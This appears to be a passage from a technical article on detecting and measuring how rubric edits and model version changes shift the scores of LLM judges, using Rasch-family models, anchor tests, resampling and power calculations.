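This cancellation is one attraction of comparative judgement in examinations. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, point out that it does not matter where a judge would place each piece of work on a scale, as long as the judge can see the difference between two pieces. They add the condition that judges share a set of criteria, which a rubric edit may change.

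Analysts usually fit such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that A beats B are θ_A − θ_B. *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) notes that education researchers interpret it as a conditional Rasch model. This is because, if the judge passes or fails each answer independently and exactly one passes, the odds that it is A are e^(θ_A − θ_B), whatever the severity. If A has a quality of 1.0 and B has 0.2, A wins 69 per cent of the time under both a harsh rubric and a lenient one.

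The medical and coding shifts would usually cancel too. Two answers to the same medical question both lose 0.8 logits, so the preference between them stays the same. Only a comparison between a medical answer and a coding answer would reveal the edit, but judges normally compare answers to the same task.

An edit can change a preference only if the two answers differ in some feature that it affects. Let x be 1 for a report with repair advice and 0 for a report without, and let φ be the advantage that the new version gives to advice:

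log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + φ(x_A − x_B)

If φ is 0.8 and the reports are otherwise equal, the one with advice wins 69 per cent of comparisons instead of 50. The team has to include pairs in which only one report contains advice, because other pairs provide no information about φ. An edit can also change how strongly the judge responds to quality itself. If it makes the judge worse at telling good answers from bad ones, every preference moves towards 50 per cent.

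### Changes of origin, order and resolution

The most detailed evidence on shifts that a severity term cannot represent comes from replacing a judge's language model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the rubric fixed and compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2. The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

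Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and w is the weight of each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers every total, and g converts the total into a score. A new version of the rubric can change the scores in three ways.

| Kind of change | What changes | What happens to the scores | Recommended action |
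|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset, b | They all shift, in the same order | Recalibrate |
| Order | The weights, w | Some pairs swap places | Re-score |
| Resolution | The conversion, g, becomes nearly flat | Most proposals get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Only a change of origin corresponds to severity in the Rasch model. Changing the weights of criteria can reverse the order of proposals. Suppose one proposal rates 3 for soundness and 1 for novelty, and another rates 1 and 3. Their totals are 7 and 5 if soundness counts double, but 5 and 7 if novelty does. No order-preserving rule can convert the first pair of totals into the second. Zhang and Yang prove that, when proposals vary enough, such a rule exists only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

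#### What the three updates did

The table shows the average difference between the older and newer judges, excluding the anchors, in standard deviations of the scores. A positive number means the newer judge is stricter. The thirds are based on the human reviewers' overall scores.

| Update | All proposals | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.41 |
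| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.26 | −0.30 |

Qwen became more lenient on proposals at every quality level, which is close to a shift in the scale's origin. Gemma became much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Gemma's average shift of +0.11 is compatible with no change and does not describe the shift in any third of the proposals.

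Gemma's shift was largely an improvement. The gap between its average scores for sound and flawed anchors grew from 1.0 to 3.9 within-group standard deviations. Gemma 4's scores also had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Adjusting Gemma 4 to match its predecessor would undo this improvement.

A single severity term can't explain the reversal between weak and strong proposals, but a wider spread of scores could, even if the judge still ranked the proposals in the same order. Rank correlations are better evidence that the order changed. Kendall's correlation between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 was 0.51, whereas repeating the scoring with the same version gave 0.70 for Gemma 3 and 0.82 for Gemma 4. Qwen's order changed less, with a correlation of 0.61 between versions, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 when the same version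 repeated the scoring.

Zhang and Yang also tried to predict the new scores with a linear map, which multiplies each old score by one constant and adds another. For both Qwen and Gemma, the map removed less than 8 per cent of the spread in the differences between old and new scores on individual proposals. This is stronger evidence that the edit changed what is measured for Gemma than for Qwen. When the judges scored the proposals again, the differences had a reliability of 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. Most of Gemma's spread therefore came from stable changes in how it scored particular proposals, while most of Qwen's was random error, which no map could have removed.

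A linear map fitted on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the gap in Qwen's average. For Gemma, even maps fitted on 80 proposals removed less than two thirds of the gap in 77 per cent of trials.

#### A judge that gives nearly everything the same score

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score. From its average score alone, it appears only more lenient than version 3.1. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal and listed more defects for flawed anchors than for sound ones, so the failure was in converting its assessments into scores.

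Changing the sampling temperature did not help, but paraphrasing the rubric partly did. At the usual temperature, the paraphrase reduced the share of anchors with the most common score from 90 to 65 per cent, though the scores remained less spread out than version 3.1's. The paraphrase had little effect on the spread of version 3.1's scores.

The collapse also depended on the domain. On 48 short programs, half of them with planted bugs, Mistral-Small 3.2 used a range of scores, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than version 3.1. Qwen had become clearly more lenient on proposals but showed no detectable shift on code. These results show that a shift measured on one kind of work may not apply to another, but they don't cleanly measure the interaction between version and domain because the two tasks used different rubrics.

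Zhang and Yang also checked whether the judges' assessments had changed or only their scores, by having another language model compare the two versions' rationales for each proposal. Among proposals whose score moved by at least a point, the assessment was essentially the same for 46 per cent with Qwen, 19 per cent with Gemma and 16 per cent with Mistral. For Gemma and Mistral, most changes in score came with changes in the defects cited. No person checked this coding, but a team could make the same comparison after a rubric edit to see whether the judge had become stricter or was applying different criteria.

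#### The anchor test

Before a new judge replaces an old one, Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls, in which both score a small set of anchors several times. The team then asks three questions in order:

1. Has the scale collapsed? If more than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the team should not use the new judge.
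2. Has the order changed? If the versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the team should re-score old work with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Do decisions change at the pass mark? If they change for more than 10 per cent of the anchors, the team should recalibrate the scores.

Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. Both pairs met the test's criteria for recalibration. For the GPT pair, recalibration reduced disagreement at the pass mark from 33 to 19 per cent on 220 other proposals.

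However, the rule they applied to these pairs left out the full test's question about rank order. On the anchors, the two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with each other, while each version's correlation with itself was about 0.9. Taken literally, the full test would have recommended re-scoring. The anchors also gave a poor estimate of the size of some shifts. Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals, and GPT's was 0.45 and 0.73. A set that includes deliberately sound and flawed work can be used to classify a change without showing how large the change will be on ordinary work.

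#### What applies to rubric edits

Zhang and Yang changed the model, not the rubric, so their results do not show how often a rubric edit changes the order of answers or how large the effect is. But the three kinds of change do not depend on the cause, and a team can run the same anchor test when the rubric changes and the model stays the same. Changes of order may well be more common after rubric edits than after model changes, because adding a criterion or changing the importance of an existing one deliberately alters the weights.

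The Mistral paraphrase shows that wording can affect resolution in one model and hardly affect it in its predecessor, so an edit could presumably cause a collapse in resolution as well as relieve one. Zhang and Yang also added irrelevant background facts to the prompt, which narrowed the gap between versions by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, at least as much as relevant facts did. An edit that adds text may therefore shift scores through the extra text alone. A control rewording of similar length would help detect this.

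### Models with more terms

Analysts have extended the Rasch model to represent some of these changes. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* gives formulas for the number of parameters in several such models. The table shows the resulting counts for 100 answers, five criteria, a four-point scale and six raters, which could be three judges each using two rubric versions.

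| Model | What it allows | Parameters besides answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch | One severity for each rater | 13 |
| Ueno (2008) | Raters who use only part of the scale; criteria that differ in discrimination | 27 |
| Uto (2016) | Raters who differ in consistency; separate thresholds for each criterion | 30 |
| Patz (1999) | A separate severity for each rater on each criterion | 45 |

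If every rater scores every answer, the design yields 3,000 scores, so 45 parameters are not many. But some of the parameters are hard to estimate because they depend on scores that rarely occur.

#### Separate thresholds

Thresholds can differ between rubric versions as well as between raters. Suppose the thresholds on a scale from 0 to 3 are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and an edit that rewrites only the description of the top score raises the last one to 2.5. For an answer of quality 1.0, the chance of a 3 falls from 30 to 14 per cent, and the chance of at least a 2 falls from 80 to 75 per cent. A single severity term would spread the same change evenly over the three thresholds, giving 22 and 71 per cent. It would therefore understate the effect on top scores and overstate the effect at a pass mark of 2.

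*When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* presents a model for raters who are harsher at some points on the scale than at others. In simulations and real data, such differences changed pass–fail decisions, and ignoring them biased the estimates of overall severity. The Facets program can give each combination of rater and item its own thresholds, as Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* shows.

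The drawback is that severity becomes several numbers, some of them imprecise. If a judge gives the top score only ten times, the standard error of the last threshold is at least 0.3 logits. A judge like Mistral-Small 3.2, which gives nearly everything the same score, would provide almost no information about the other thresholds.

#### Severity that changes along a sequence

A team that edits its rubric every week might want to use earlier versions to improve the estimate for the latest. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) does this for human raters. It draws each rater's severity in one period from a normal distribution centred on that rater's severity in the previous period, with a spread that differs between raters.

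In simulations, this reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every examinee, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each examinee. Dividing the same scores among more periods generally increased the error. With sparse data, the results also depended on how much drift the analyst expected. Expecting very little made the estimates too stable, while allowing for a lot made stable raters look erratic.

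This approach suits gradual drift better than rubric edits. An edit can change severity abruptly, and a statistical model designed for small steps would pull the new estimate towards the old one and understate the edit's effect. The approach could be more useful for tracking a judge between edits, when the rubric hasn't changed and, as far as the team knows, neither has the judge's underlying LLM.

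#### Discrimination and individual answers

Generalized many-facet models also let raters differ in discrimination, as Choi and colleagues' model does for prompt variants, so they can represent part of what happened with Gemma. But again, no single number of logits then describes how much harsher a version is. The models still give each answer one θ, so a change in discrimination cannot reverse the order of two answers.

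*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds a term for each rater's extra severity towards each subject. If we treat rubric versions as raters and answers as subjects, the spread of these terms shows how much a version's severity varies from answer to answer. A team would not have to guess in advance whether the edit affects medical answers, long ones or those without repair advice.

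Mignemi and colleagues tested their models on 100 volunteers who each rated ten odours for pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility. They compared predictive fit using WAIC, where lower is better. Allowing deviations for individual odours, by rater and by item, reduced WAIC from 11,159 to 9,660. Also allowing ratings to depend on the previous odour and on position in the sequence reduced it only slightly further, to 9,646. These sequence terms would be even less useful for a judge that grades each answer in a separate call, because no previous answer can affect the grade.

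Estimating terms for individual answers takes much more data than estimating a single severity. Six raters and 100 answers require 600 terms, and with only one pass/fail verdict from each rater on each answer, the team cannot tell a real deviation from random error. It needs scores on several criteria or repeated runs. It also has to look for the pattern by reading the answers with the largest deviations and working out what they have in common.

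## Does the Rasch model add anything to grading the same answers twice and comparing averages?

If a judge grades the same answers with the old and new versions of a rubric, the average difference in score already shows how much harsher or more lenient the edit made the judge. Suppose the average score on 200 answers falls from 3.4 to 3.1, and the differences on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√200, or 0.057, so the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 0.19 to 0.41 points. The team can also check whether the edit affected some kinds of answers more than others by averaging the differences separately for medical and coding answers.

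Grading the same answers twice and comparing averages is hard to improve on. It gives the result in the points the team uses, and it works even if the scores fit the Rasch model badly. When every judge has graded every answer, the Rasch model can't even change the order of the judges. The program matches each judge's expected total to its actual one, so a lower total on the same answers always means a higher severity. This explains why Sunkavalli found that the model's estimates matched the raw averages. Sunkavalli concludes that in a complete design the model is "a convenience, not a rescue". Examination boards need it because most of their raters never see most of the work.

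### Where the model still helps

Teams that use LLM judges can have gaps in their data too, for instance when a provider withdraws a model, as happened during Sunkavalli's study. Suppose Judge A graded last year's answers with the old rubric and is no longer available. If the team kept those answers, Judge B can grade them with both versions. If B is 0.5 logits harsher than A under the old version, and the new version makes B another 0.3 logits harsher, then B under the new version is 0.8 logits harsher than A was under the old one. The team can then put both years' results on one scale, although it still can't tell how the edit would have affected A.

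The model also helps when groups of answers differ in quality, because a uniform shift in logits changes pass rates most for borderline answers. If a team's medical answers are very strong and its coding answers are middling, a shift of 0.8 logits in both might lower the pass rate by 5 percentage points for medicine and 20 for coding. That difference will matter to customers, but it isn't evidence that a clause in the rubric penalises code.

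For the same reason, a shift measured in points on the anchor set may not apply to next month's answers if their quality is different. If the Rasch model is right, a shift measured in logits will still apply.

The model's errors can also show where a single shift fails to explain the scores. A team can fit one severity for each rubric version and list the answers whose scores are furthest from the model's predictions. Middling answers would dominate a list of the largest score changes because their scores have the most room to move. The model accounts for this, so an excellent answer that unexpectedly fails will stand out. Before interpreting such errors, Cong and colleagues check that the raters used all five score categories and that the estimates are precise enough to tell the summaries apart.

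None of this requires special Rasch software. *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet Rasch model is a special case of a common type of regression, in which each examinee has a random intercept and the judges and questions have fixed effects. The article also extends the model so that a judge's severity can depend on characteristics of the examinee. For a rubric edit, severity would similarly depend on the rubric version and on whether the answer contains, say, repair advice.

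### Ten runs are not ten independent ratings

The main statistical danger of using the Rasch model comes from having an LLM grade the same answer repeatedly, which is easy to do. The Rasch model gives each answer a quality, θ, which accounts for whatever all of the answer's scores have in common. It has no term for one judge's particular reaction to one answer under one version of the rubric. If the judge repeats that reaction on every run, the program counts each repeat as new evidence.

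Suppose that after an edit five reports go from pass to fail and two go from fail to pass. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 45 per cent of the time, so there is no good evidence of a shift. If the team runs the judge ten times with each version and gets the same verdicts every time, the counts become 50 and 20. A program that treats these as independent would put the probability below 0.1 per cent, even though the evidence still comes from only seven reports.

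If N ratings of an item have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth this many independent ratings:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to repeated judgments by the same model. Ten ratings gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings, so a standard error calculated as if all ten were independent is typically about 2.7 times too small. Even for the model whose ratings were least correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of ratings could raise it to 2.

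Comparing two rubric versions removes part of this correlation, because a judge that overrates an answer under one version will often overrate it under the other. The comparison does not remove the judge's reaction to the edit itself.

Scoring the same essay repeatedly doesn't make a judge more accurate either. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve judges gave acceptably reproducible scores with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four English essay sets, even the most accurate judge was further from the human scores than the two human raters were from each other. Sunkavalli used only the first scoring of each essay to check how well the scores fit the Rasch model, because the repeated scorings were not independent.

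### The hierarchical rater model

Testing researchers had already met this problem with human raters. The ordinary many-facet Rasch model assumes that ratings are independent after accounting for the student's ability, the question's difficulty and the rater's severity. If that were true, a thousand raters could determine a student's ability almost exactly from one short answer. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) corrects this by adding a step between the student and the raters.

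In the first stage of their model, the student's ability and the question's difficulty determine the chances of each possible "ideal rating", the score that an unbiased and perfectly consistent rater would give this piece of work. In the second stage, each rater tries to report the ideal rating but makes errors. The probability that a rater gives score k is proportional to

exp(−(k − ξ − b)² / (2s²))

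where ξ is the ideal rating, b is the rater's bias (negative for a harsh rater) and s is the rater's inconsistency. Suppose the ideal rating is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a slightly harsh rater has b = −0.25 and s = 0.43. This rater gives a 3 about 78 per cent of the time, a 2 about 20 per cent of the time and a 4 about 1 per cent of the time. More raters make us more certain of the ideal rating, but it remains the rating of a single piece of work. To learn more about the student's ability, we need more work from the student.

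Patz and colleagues tested the model on a mathematics assessment in Florida, in which 38 raters scored 557 pupils' responses to 11 questions. For five example pupils, they compared the uncertainty intervals for ability with two ratings of each response and with six. If the extra ratings had been independent evidence, the intervals would have shrunk by about 40 per cent. The largest reduction was 12 per cent, and two intervals became wider. With two ratings per response, going from three questions to eleven narrowed the intervals by 20 to 44 per cent.

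The hierarchical model also fit the Florida data far better than the ordinary one. Its Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was lower by more than 20,000, and a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence. In a simulation with two ratings per response, Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model estimated ability better than a standard model that ignores raters. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre considers this line of research to be at an early stage and would include the probability that each possible rating is the ideal one.

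For LLM judges, the "student" could be the system under evaluation and the "work" its answers. Using the model would then stop a team from treating 50 grades for each of 20 answers as precise knowledge of the system's quality. The model is less suitable for measuring the effect of an edit. Two of the Florida raters were so consistent that they almost always gave the ideal rating, and the model could not determine their bias. For both, the interval ran from about −0.45 to +0.44 of a score point, because any bias in that range leads to the same ratings. An LLM judge with its randomness turned down may behave the same way.

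The ideal rating is also only the raters' consensus. If every rating comes from the same LLM, an error it makes on every run will count as part of the answer's quality. Using different LLMs helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences are logically related. Their errors were so similar that the panel was worth about two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

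### Resampling by answer

The bootstrap is a simpler way to avoid false precision. From a set of 200 answers, the team draws 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn answer keeps all its scores, from every run, judge and rubric version. The team calculates the shift for this new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as its interval. The bootstrap makes no assumption about how the scores of one answer are related, so ten identical runs give the same interval as one.

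Resampling whole items also works with Rasch estimates, and Sunkavalli used it for the judges' severities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges on several altered versions of each item. It also resamples the original items rather than their altered versions, because versions of the same item share most of their content.

Sometimes the answers are related, and intervals that treat them as independent can be too narrow. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to their prompts, contains items that come from the same source document, so it also reports intervals based on resampling whole documents. Its conclusions were the same with both kinds of interval. In Asgari and colleagues' security task, the 72 reports describe only 12 cloud accounts. A team that wants to know how an edit would affect reports on other accounts should therefore resample accounts,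 though with only 12, even those intervals would be rough.

### What other methods can attribute

The table compares paired differences with three alternatives.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Paired differences | The direction and size of a judge's shift, overall or by group | How old and new scores compare when no answer has both |
| Generalizability theory | How much of the variance comes from judges, versions and their interactions | The direction of a shift |
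| Regression on human scores and features of the answers | Which features the judge rewards more or less than people do | Which of several related features is responsible |
| Monitoring with human-labelled anchors | Whether a fall in scores comes from the system or the judge | Whether the judge's model or its prompt changed |

Generalizability theory does not show the direction of a difference, because it works with variances. If two rubric versions have average scores half a point apart, the variance between them is 0.125, whichever is harsher. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied it to 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students, scored by two human raters and seven AI raters. The AI raters differed less from one another in severity than the two human raters did, but they disagreed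 more about which students were better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. These results help decide how many raters and tasks an examination needs, but finding out which models were harsh requires an analysis like Jiao and colleagues' Rasch study.

The regression approach compares the judge with people. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, call their version Bridge. In simplified form, it is

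judge's score = c × human score + g × feature

where both scores are on an underlying continuous scale, and the feature might be the length of the answer. If g is zero, the judge treats the feature as people do. On BiGGen-Bench, all six of their judges gave longer responses lower scores than people's ratings would predict.

A team could fit Bridge once for each rubric version and compare the values of g. This would show whether an edit had brought the judge's treatment of repair advice closer to people's or moved it further away, which a severity estimate can't show. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. When the team compares versions using the same answers and human labels, it knows that the edit caused the change in g. But if reports with repair advice are also longer, it can't tell whether the judge is responding to the advice or the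 length. Bridge also needs human labels, and a misspecified equation can give misleading results.

#### Who drifted?

The fourth method is for a team that sees its scores fall and doesn't know why. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) sets aside a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors, and has the current judge re-score one of them at regular intervals. The anchors don't change, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. One monitor checks for this, and a second tracks the scores of new answers. The method concludes that the system got worse if only the second monitor raises an alarm, or if the anchor monitor raises one much later. It attributes any other alarm to a change in the judge.

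Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate has another chance to go wrong each time the team repeats it. When Li repeated an ordinary test after every new anchor score, it raised an alarm in 75 per cent of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. An alarm at that point is therefore reliable even if the team checks after every score. With ten such series, one in each direction for each of five criteria, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 10 per cent. In the simulations, it was 3 per cent.

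One of Li's tests used a real prompt edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded about 1,500 chatbot responses twice, the second time with a prompt that told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower score when torn between two. The table shows the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.152 |
| Correctness | −0.120 |
| Coherence | −0.092 |
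| Complexity | −0.043 |
| Verbosity | +0.025 |

Even a general instruction to be strict affected some criteria more than others, at least when measured in points. On a second dataset, of summaries, scores fell on all four criteria, by 0.097 to 0.230 points. Simple paired differences were enough to show this, without a further model.

In the monitoring test, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot responses and in every run on the summaries. On the chatbot responses, the anchor alarm typically came 370 answers after the edit.

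Such monitoring is most useful between edits, when a provider may change a model without notice. A team that edits its own rubric knows when the change happened and can compare the versions immediately. Li's method also pools the anchors from all topics, so it is weak at detecting a change that affects only one topic. If the team meant to raise its standard, the old human labels no longer match what it wants, and an alarm would only confirm that the edit worked.

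### Checking one edit

A team can combine these methods into a procedure for a single edit.

1. Freeze the answers and the model. The answers should cover every kind of work the judge normally sees, with plenty of borderline cases and some pairs that differ only in what the edit is about. The team should record the model's exact version and settings.
2. Score every answer with the old version, the new version and several control rewordings of each. Mixing the calls in random order ensures that an unannounced change in the model affects all the versions about equally. Scoring everything a second time with the old version shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.
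3. Estimate the overall effect as the average paired difference, with an interval from resampling by answer. If the answers differ a lot in quality or some scores are missing, fit the Rasch model as well.
4. Estimate the interactions, meaning the differences in the effect between kinds of answer, criteria, levels of quality and judges. The team should choose these comparisons in advance, because 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent level will produce one false alarm on average. It should also check that the new version hasn't given nearly every answer the same score, as Zhang and Yang's anchor test does.
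5. Compare the effect with the noise floor, which is the range of shifts that the control rewordings produce.
6. Ask people whether the shift was intended. They should grade a sample of the answers whose scores changed and some whose scores did not, by the standard the team now wants and without knowing which version gave which score.

If these human graders agree with the new scores, the team can keep the edit and adjust the pass mark or its old results. If they don't, the interactions show which clause to examine first. The team can then use Asgari and colleagues' gates to help decide which parts of the revision to accept.

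#### How many answers?

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift at the 5 per cent level, the number of answers is approximately

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the paired differences / shift)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. To detect a 40-point shift on a 1,000-point scale when the differences have a standard deviation of 80, a team needs (2.8 × 80/40)² = 31.4, or about 32 answers. An exact calculation for the t-test gives 34. The standard deviation of 80 is realistic, since Sunkavalli's standard deviations ranged from 47 to 104, but those were for averages of three runs, and single runs would vary more.

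The table shows how the number changes with the question.

| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a 40-point shift | 32 |
| Detect a 20-point shift | 126 |
| Detect a 40-point difference between the shifts for medical and coding answers | 63 of each kind |
| Detect a 40-point shift when each version grades different answers | 318 for each version |

The last row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 180 points in scores across answers. Grading the same answers twice removes most of that variation from the comparison, which is why 32 answers can be enough where 636 would otherwise be needed. The third row shows why a test large enough to detect the overall effect may be too small to detect the interactions.

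For the same precision, grading more answers takes fewer judge calls than grading each answer repeatedly. Suppose the edit's true effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 60 points, and random variation between runs accounts for the rest of the 80-point standard deviation. Averaging five runs per answer with each version of the rubric reduces the number of answers needed from 32 to 21 but raises the number of calls from 64 to 210. Even with unlimited runs, the team would need 18 answers.
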